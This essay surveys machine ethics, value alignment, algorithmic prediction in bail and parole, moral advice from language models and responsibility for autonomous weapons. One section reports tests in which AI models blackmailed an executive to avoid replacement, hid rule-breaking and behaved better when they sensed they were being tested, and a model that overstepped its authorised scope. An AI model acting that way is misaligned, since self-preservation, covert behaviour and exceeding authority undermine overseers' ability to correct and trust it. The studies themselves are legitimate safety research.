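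In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen described how machines might gradually get further than this. A machine has only operational morality if its designers have anticipated the situations it will meet and decided what it should do in each. It has functional morality if it can itself detect and respond to moral considerations, whether or not it is conscious. Full moral agency goes beyond functional morality. Wallach and Allen measured progress by how independently a machine acts and how sensitive it is to morally relevant facts. An aircraft's autopilot acts quite independently but isn't very sensitive, while the Andersons' program is more sensitive but only gives advice.

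The barn controller has operational morality, and the drought shows why that may not be enough. Wallach and Allen favoured combining principles with learning from examples, and didn't expect designers to manage with either alone. Their approach leaves aside the dispute between Véliz and Semler, which is reasonable for engineers. A critic can still say that a machine has to understand moral considerations to detect them in new cases, and the name "functional morality" doesn't explain how it would.

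### Should anyone build moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that machine ethicists have never given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They define these as robots that reason about moral questions without a human's input at the time, and whose decisions go beyond safety and security. The reasons they examine include preventing harm, winning public trust, preventing immoral use, and the hope that such robots would reason better than people or that building them would teach us about human morality. They also reject the idea that such robots are inevitable. They conclude that machine ethicists bear the burden of proof, and that commercial development should not proceed until somebody meets it.

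The distinction between safety and morality is important here. A barn gate that stops closing when a cow is in the way prevents harm without needing moral reasoning. Many machines, such as hospital beds, are used where moral questions come up but don't have to answer them. For machines like these, van Wynsberghe and Robbins are surely right that good engineering is enough.

In 2020 Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing moral machines responsibly. They expected robots and AI to become increasingly involved in people's social lives, where moral skills would be hard to do without. The Andersons later worked on a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses his pills, the robot can keep reminding him, tell the doctor or leave him alone. Telling the doctor may protect his health but reveals something he wanted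 to keep private, while leaving him alone respects his choice but may harm him. Safety is hard to separate from ethics here, because whatever the engineers program the robot to do takes a side on a moral question.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the engineers should decide this in advance, with the patient's agreement, leaving the robot nothing to reason about. That works if there are only a few situations to plan for, but it is much harder for a system that talks to people about anything they bring up. Formosa and Ryan have the better argument about such systems, though it supports building them only if the systems reason well enough about morality. A robot that handles moral questions badly may be worse than one that calls a nurse. Companies already sell language models that discuss these questions with millions of people, so the more urgent problem is which values the models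 should follow.

### Whose values?

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow. An invented case shows how they differ. A farmer has had chest pains, and her doctor has booked a heart test for Thursday morning. A buyer wants to visit the farm at the same time, so the farmer tells her AI assistant to cancel the test.

| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
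|---|---|
| Her instructions | Cancel the test |
| Her intentions | Move the test to Friday, since she only wanted Thursday free |
| The preferences her behaviour reveals | Cancel it and stop booking others, since she missed the last three |
| The preferences she would have if informed and rational | Keep the test, if she would want it after learning what chest pains can mean |
| Her interests | Keep the test, whatever she would want |
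| Moral values | Tell her why cancelling is dangerous, offer her Friday, then leave the decision to her |

If the assistant cancels the test, it does what she asked, and she may die of a heart attack that the doctor could have prevented. So following a person's instructions can go against her interests. But an assistant that secretly kept the appointment would be making a decision that belongs to her. Gabriel makes the related point that something, such as theft, can be in a person's interest without being right.

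Machines may follow instructions too literally. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program was meant to win the race but was rewarded for its score, so it went in circles collecting points and never finished.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide too. Any pattern of choices fits many different goals. The farmer might have missed her appointments because she fears bad news, is busy or doesn't care about her health. Her ordinary choices also reveal little about what she would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click on a link without valuing it or benefiting from it. Gabriel notes that preferences can also adapt to hardship, so people who have always had little may stop hoping for more. Full information doesn't remove every problem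 either, since a cruel person may remain cruel when he knows all the facts.

A system that follows the farmer's instructions, intentions or preferences protects cow 412 only as far as the farmer cares about her. One that serves interests could count the cow's directly, but somebody would have to decide whose interests count and how to settle conflicts between them. Gabriel raises this question about animals and people not yet born. He prefers to give AI principles that let people direct it but limit what it may do to others. That raises the question of who chooses the principles. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in.

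Gabriel also observes that a system can only follow people's beliefs about what is valuable, which may be wrong. Training it on examples doesn't avoid this, because someone must choose the examples, as the Andersons had to choose their ethicists. The way a machine learns may also distort the values it takes from people. Gabriel suggests that a system trained to maximise a reward fits more easily with utilitarianism than with rights. If the farmer believes that nobody may ever separate a cow from a newborn calf, such a system may treat the separation as a harm that enough milk could outweigh.

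### Values instead of rules

AI companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and they disagree about how far a model should have its own values. OpenAI's approach is closer to the executor's. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec rank instructions from OpenAI, businesses that use the model and individual users. The model should interpret these instructions according to their intent, and it may pursue only goals that follow from them and from the Model Spec. OpenAI tells it not to adopt other goals, such as preserving itself or enforcing morality on its own initiative.

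In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It also worries that a model could learn the wrong lesson from a rule. A model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions an emotional problem, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to generalise that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic includes the welfare of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh, so a cow's interests would at least have a place in its deliberations.

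Anthropic keeps some fixed rules, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values, because training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing. This is a sensible precaution, and it shows that Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method to work by itself.

Tests by Anthropic suggest that a model under pressure may not act on the values it expresses in ordinary conversation. In June 2025 the company placed 16 models, its own and other companies', in simulated offices where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.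 The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office.

Training can help a good deal. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had taught two models to reason, before acting, about a set of principles against secretly breaking rules or hiding information. In a range of tests, the rate of covert behaviour by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models were also more likely to recognise that someone was testing them, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is checking.

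Those models are now old, but the problem has persisted in much more capable ones. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system may exceed its authority because it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly, so the test results don't show that the model had purposes of its own. But respecting the limits of one's authority is part of acting on someone else's values. The farmer might let a controller call the vet but keep decisions about slaughter for herself. If the controller then sends a sick cow to slaughter to protect the herd, it may serve her wish for healthy animals, but it overrides her wish to make that decision.

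## Do automated decisions serve people better or worse than human ones?

Many defenders of automation argue that people affected by a decision care mainly about how it turns out for them. A defendant whom a judge wrongly jails gains little from the judge's conscience. Human decision-makers are often tired, biased and inconsistent, so a machine might serve people better without valuing anything. This claim is partly empirical, and researchers have been collecting evidence on it for almost a century.

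### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

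The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an impression, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the facts. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in all of them, although he at first scored one as a win for the experts. In one study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page form about their lives. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's college grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

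By the 1990s, William Grove and his colleagues could find 136 studies that compared formulas with experts, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. They left out any in which the formula had information that the experts lacked. They counted a difference as a win only if it was at least as large as the difference between being right 50 per cent of the time and 60 per cent.

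| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Experts clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than human judgement. Formulas clearly outperformed human judgement in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

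In about half of the studies, neither formulas nor experts clearly did better, so it is an exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are generally cheaper. That makes sense for a bank assessing loans, but someone who would rather deal with a person could count a tie the other way. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so we can't tell from them when an expert would be the better choice. The experts' experience and training made little or no difference to the results.

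### Why crude formulas work

Formulas can predict better than people even without the best weight for each fact, because the exact weights often hardly matter. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) by comparing people's predictions with those of formulas whose weights were equal or even random, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

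Facts must be on the same scale before they can be added with equal weights. In an invented example, a graduate school must choose between Ann, who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and Beth, who has 680 and 3.7. Applicants average 650 on the test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 100 and 0.2. Ann is 1 standard deviation above average on the test and 1 below in grades, so her total is 0. Beth is 0.3 above on the test and 1 above in grades, so her total is 1.3 and the school picks her.

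The table gives the correlation between predictions and results in the five studies Dawes cites. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| What people had to predict | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
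| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Simple algebra shows why rough weights can be good enough. Suppose one school ranks applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale. The schools disagree about which fact matters more, but the correlation between their scores is still (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8, so they will choose many of the same people.

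Dawes notes that this tolerance depends on the facts not being negatively correlated, which they often are when interests conflict. Let X be how good an option is for the farm and Y how good it is for the cow, with a correlation of −0.8 because what helps one usually harms the other. The correlation between the same two formulas is then (4 − 4) / (5 − 3.2) = 0, so the scores from a controller that gives the farm double weight would be uncorrelated with the scores from one that gives the cow double weight. Rough weights may therefore be fine for predicting whether cow 412 will recover, but not for deciding how much her recovery is worth.

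Dawes thought experts were still needed to decide which facts to look for. He thought they were good at that but bad at combining what they found. In a study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was fatal for all of them. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did. In Brian Cantwell Smith's terms, the formula helped with the reckoning after the doctors had noticed what was on the slide.

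Dawes also answered the complaint that such methods treat people as mere numbers. At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a woman say it was "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her without an interview. He replied that the department wouldn't have learned what she was like from an interview either, and that her grades represented three and a half years of work. He added that some of the worst doctors talk to their patients at length, order few tests and grieve at the funerals. This example counts against the idea that feeling makes decisions better, although it doesn't show that doctors who grieve are usually bad doctors.

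### Noise

A formula that imitates an expert can predict better than the expert, as the second column of figures shows. To build one, a researcher works out how much weight the expert has tended to give each fact, then applies those weights to every case. The formula adds no knowledge to the expert's. Its main advantage is that it treats the same facts the same way every time, whereas an expert's answer may vary with her mood or the previous case.

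Psychologists call unwanted variation in decisions noise. The economist Mullainathan points out that different judges treat similar defendants differently, and that a single judge's decisions also change from day to day. Noise differs from bias, which is a consistent error in one direction. If one farmer calls the vet for every slight limp and her neighbour waits a week, their cows may get help at about the right time on average, but many will get it too early or too late.

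In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. All the judges agreed on prison in only three cases. In one case, the average sentence was 1.1 years but the longest was 15 years. A real defendant in such a case would have had good reason to care which judge he got, even if every judge was conscientious.

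The evidence that tiredness affects judges is weaker than many people assume. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a food break. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Hunger or fatigue may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than people often claim.

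A fixed formula has no noise, but it can still be biased. The hospital program that used cost to measure need consistently underestimated the needs of Black patients. Noise in human decisions at least gives some people a chance of getting a decision-maker who doesn't share the common error, and they have another chance if they can appeal.

### The bail study

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a program could make this decision better. Using records of more than 550,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, they trained a program to predict what a defendant would do if released. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the study's main measure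 of "crime" is failure to appear.

The records show what released defendants did, but nobody can know what the jailed ones would have done. Suppose a judge jails a man the program would release. His file may look harmless, but he may have told the judge he didn't intend to come back to court, so we can't assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the 10 riskiest. The researchers know whether each of the 90 appeared. If 6 of those 10 failed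 to appear, the program would have released 80 people, as the strict judge did, but with 12 failures instead of 15.

This comparison works only for a program that is stricter than the most lenient judges. To estimate what would happen if the program decided every case, the researchers had to use the records of released defendants to predict how similar defendants who were jailed would have behaved. In that simulation, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequality, so the researchers checked for these too. The program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

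These gains are large, but they come from a simulation and would be smaller if judges knew more about the people they jailed than the researchers allowed for. Not every program produces such gains. *Psychological AI* criticises COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for over a million defendants. The tool draws on more than 130 variables, yet its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

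In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment behind that criticism and got almost the same result. But in the three other datasets they examined, algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was especially large when people weren't told after each prediction whether they were right. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback either, so this condition was closer to that of a court.

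### What judges did with risk scores

Courts usually give the risk score to a judge, who makes the decision. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that aimed to keep low-risk offenders out of jail. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants, but the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

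Algorithmic recommendations seem to affect judges' bail decisions in close cases. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, Kentucky adopted a new points system in March 2011 that classed defendants as low risk (up to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). Judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, and Albright (2025) used this difference in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to estimate the recommendations' effect. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who can point to a recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, judges were considering the blame they might face as well as the defendant's risk of offending.

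Judges often overrule the score, and they may be right to do so. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people may also see exceptions where there are none.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city recognised exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same proportion of defendants, so that judges didn't look worse merely for being lenient. On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct (missing court or being rearrested) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and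 nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar files, so the difference probably lay in how they used information that wasn't in the file. In Angelova and colleagues' survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

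This is some of the best evidence for the kind of judgment Smith described, because these few judges noticed something relevant that the algorithm's categories left out. But it also suggests that most judges don't do this reliably. Having a human make the final decision improves accuracy only if that person is skilled, and the skilled judges had about as much experience as the unskilled ones.

A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use, gives less support to replacing judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge departed from the score's recommendations in just over 30 per cent of cases, and that the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them worse.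 The trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues involved different courts and tools, so both results may be correct. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score prevented needlessly harsh decisions about women but made the judge stricter with men rated as risky.

The same information can also affect rich and poor defendants differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with an estimate of their risk. Adding the estimate lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent but raised it for poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Real cases may differ, but the experiment suggests that people can make unfair decisions using a score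 that is fair in theory.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated therefore remain largely hypothetical. Courts have mostly tested programs as advisers, and how judges use the advice matters at least as much as its accuracy.

### Moral advice from language models

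While bail programs predict what someone will do, language models can also tell people what they ought to do, and people seem to like the answers. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published a modified moral Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. They showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4 without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the computer's answers, they did better than chance. GPT-4 may have failed this part of the test because its answers seemed too good.

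In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

Both models are old, and newer ones may well give better advice. But the studies measured what readers thought of the advice, and readers will probably rate a clear, warm and confident answer highly whether or not it is sound. The reader may also be the person in the wrong, and so might not welcome good advice. A farmer who wants to avoid a vet's bill, for example, might prefer an adviser who says cow 412's limp can wait.

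Several studies from 2026 examine the reasoning itself rather than ratings. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. Most people never reach the top stages, but the models overwhelmingly used the language of stages 5 and 6, regardless of their size or the prompt. Their responses sounded much the same across dilemmas, and some models justified one course of action while choosing another. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up mature moral language in training without the development that normally leads to it, but this explanation is inferred from correlations.

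Sound reasoning should also reach the same conclusion when a question is reworded. Suppose a farmer asks a model whether slaughtering a lame cow would spare her further pain, and then whether it would mean giving up on her too soon. If the facts are the same and the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) changed only how the prompt framed each scenario, and concludes that models need to reproduce their own reasoning consistently before anyone can meaningfully give them outside values.

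However, consistent decisions can still be bad, as when a controller slaughters every lame cow. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, demonstrated this problem by training a language model at Google DeepMind to argue better about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model produced competing arguments, judged them in pairs and learned from its own verdicts. These resembled human raters' verdicts, so the training rewarded roughly what people consider a good argument. Afterwards, the model was more decisive and less affected by the order of the options. But it still tended to agree with the user too readily and had trouble with rephrased questions. Learning to make arguments that people would rate highly had not made its judgment reliably sounder.

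Making a model stick to one ethical framework doesn't seem to help either. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), forcing models to use a single framework throughout lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. They did better when they combined several frameworks in a structured way. This fits the common view that someone deciding what to do about a lame cow should consider both her pain and any promise made to her owner. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the tests' answer keys, and people may disagree about those answers.

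### Agreeing on a good outcome

Someone has to decide what counts as correct in other cases besides moral advice. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted bullets that were better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Opponents said these would cause terrible injuries. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets, mixing up what a bullet does with what the city wanted it to do. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and everyone accepted it.

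Denver was lucky because the new bullet was better than the old one on every point the policymakers had listed. The bail program could also improve on judges' decisions by reducing crime without jailing more people, but somebody would still have to choose how to use that advantage. Suppose judges jail 100 people and those they release commit 40 crimes. By the most optimistic estimates, the program could either jail 100 people and reduce the crimes to about 30, or jail about 58 people with the same 40 crimes. Data about defendants can't show whether preventing 10 crimes is worth keeping 42 more people in jail.

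The comparison also leaves out whatever nobody measured, such as a job that a defendant loses while in jail or what happens to her children. If judges take these things into account and the program doesn't, the program could look better than the judges while serving people worse. This was less of a problem in Meehl's studies, because psychologists could usually wait and see whether the parolee reoffended or the student got good grades. The farmer can also check whether cow 412 recovers in two weeks, but she can't learn by waiting how much pain would have justified the cost of treatment.

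## Which decisions may be handed to a system, and who answers for them?

Suppose the barn controller became better than the farmer at deciding which lame cows to treat, even by her own standards. She might still have reasons not to hand the decision over. If the controller made a terrible mistake, there might be nobody to answer for it. It might also be disrespectful to let a machine decide whether someone lives or dies. And if the farmer stopped making such decisions, she might forget how. Better software wouldn't remove any of these objections. Philosophers have examined them most closely in discussing weapons that choose their own targets.

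### Nobody to blame

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can do harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. He starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it. With a simple machine, the operating instructions show who had control. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

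A machine that learns doesn't stay within its instructions. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that keeps adapting to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also wasn't an ordinary defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer may still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he thinks society must either give up machines that learn, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

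In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this problem to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, and the aircraft may then have learned to make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. In that case, Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

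Sparrow argues that the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for its choice, even though she knew the risk when she sent it. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose its target.

That leaves the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that to punish it we must make it suffer. The army could dismantle the aircraft, but this wouldn't satisfy a dead soldier's family unless they believed the aircraft could suffer. If it could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for sending a machine.

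Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He considers this serious because the least we owe our enemies is that somebody answers for their deaths. If nobody does, he writes, we treat them like vermin.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, calls Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons flawed and denies that they are wrong in principle. The argument depends on a machine that chooses enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow's best evidence for this middle position is the child soldier, who makes his own decisions but is too young to answer for them. But people don't usually excuse a commander because his soldiers were children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga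 of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. He was guilty of sending them, whatever each child then did. An officer could likewise be guilty of sending a weapon that she had no good reason to trust.

### Taking responsibility in advance

If she had good reason to trust it, she could still agree beforehand to answer for whatever it did. Some philosophers think this would close the gap. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for such weapons.

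How well this works depends on what the officer agrees to. She can promise to explain what happened and, on the army's behalf, to compensate the victims. A promise can create these duties even if she did nothing wrong, much as manufacturers often have to pay for injuries caused by a defect they couldn't have prevented. But a promise can't make her guilty, just as a woman who offers to serve her brother's prison sentence for theft doesn't become guilty of the theft.

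So there may still be deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, as is already true of many accidents. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, and the public bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war, but thinks it is wrong to choose a weapon that typically produces them. His standard seems too strict if the weapon causes far fewer deaths than the alternative and the victims' families get an honest explanation and compensation.

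Worse, the person who accepts responsibility may have little power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but she hadn't designed the car or decided to test it with only one person on board.

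Taking responsibility in advance is therefore fair only if the person could have refused to use the system and can stop it. The owner of cow 412's barn meets both conditions. But the cow can't ask him for an explanation, so his promise protects her only if an inspector or a neighbour asks for one on her behalf.

### Arkin's robots and Heyns's objection

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that autonomous weapons might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating them, and very angry troops were more likely to have done so. A robot wouldn't want revenge for a dead friend. It also wouldn't need to shoot first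 to save itself, so it could wait until it was sure a man was carrying a rifle and not a spade.

Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor to check each attack before a robot fires. The governor blocks an attack unless the robot's orders require it and no rule drawn from the laws of war forbids it. It also searches for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce the harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if that harm would still be out of proportion to the military gain. Another component tracks a number that Arkin called guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. Above a certain level, the robot can no longer use some of its weapons. A further component prompts the operator to accept responsibility before the mission starts.

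Arkin was describing what future machines might do, and he favoured a moratorium until they could do better than soldiers. The laws of war are also hard to turn into rules. Whether an attack would harm civilians disproportionately depends on its purpose and on what else is happening, and the governor can only use the estimates it receives.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, granted some of Arkin's case. In a 2013 report, he noted that robots wouldn't act out of panic or spite, and that they don't rape. But he argued that fewer deaths might not be enough to justify them, because machines lack morality and mortality and so shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. He later explained this objection in terms of dignity. The machine only matches data about its target to a pattern. No person considers whether this particular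 man has to die, and he has nobody to beg for mercy.

George Orwell wrote about a case of such mercy in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but didn't, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the shot, since the laws of war don't protect a soldier for being half dressed.

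Heyns's argument would also count against some older weapons. An artillery crew seldom sees the people it kills, and nobody who lays a mine knows who will step on it. Sparrow accepts that the argument counts against mines, and thinks they are wrong partly because nobody decides who dies. That objection applies less clearly to artillery, since its commander chooses the target, but she has no opportunity to show mercy to a particular soldier either.

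The people at risk might also disagree with Heyns. In an invented example, an army is about to search a town of 10,000 civilians. Soldiers would kill 20 of them by mistake and robots would kill 10, so using robots would reduce each resident's risk of being killed from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Many residents would choose the robots, and it would be strange to overrule them for the sake of their dignity. Heyns could reply that people can't trade their dignity for safety, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery. But a resident who chooses the robots gives up much less than a slave does. Dignity is a good reason to prefer human soldiers when the risks are similar, but a weak one if robots would save many lives, which nobody has yet shown.

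### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

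The convention's latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Before it began, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The conference gave government experts two more years to work out an agreement. They may also recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Until then, the existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

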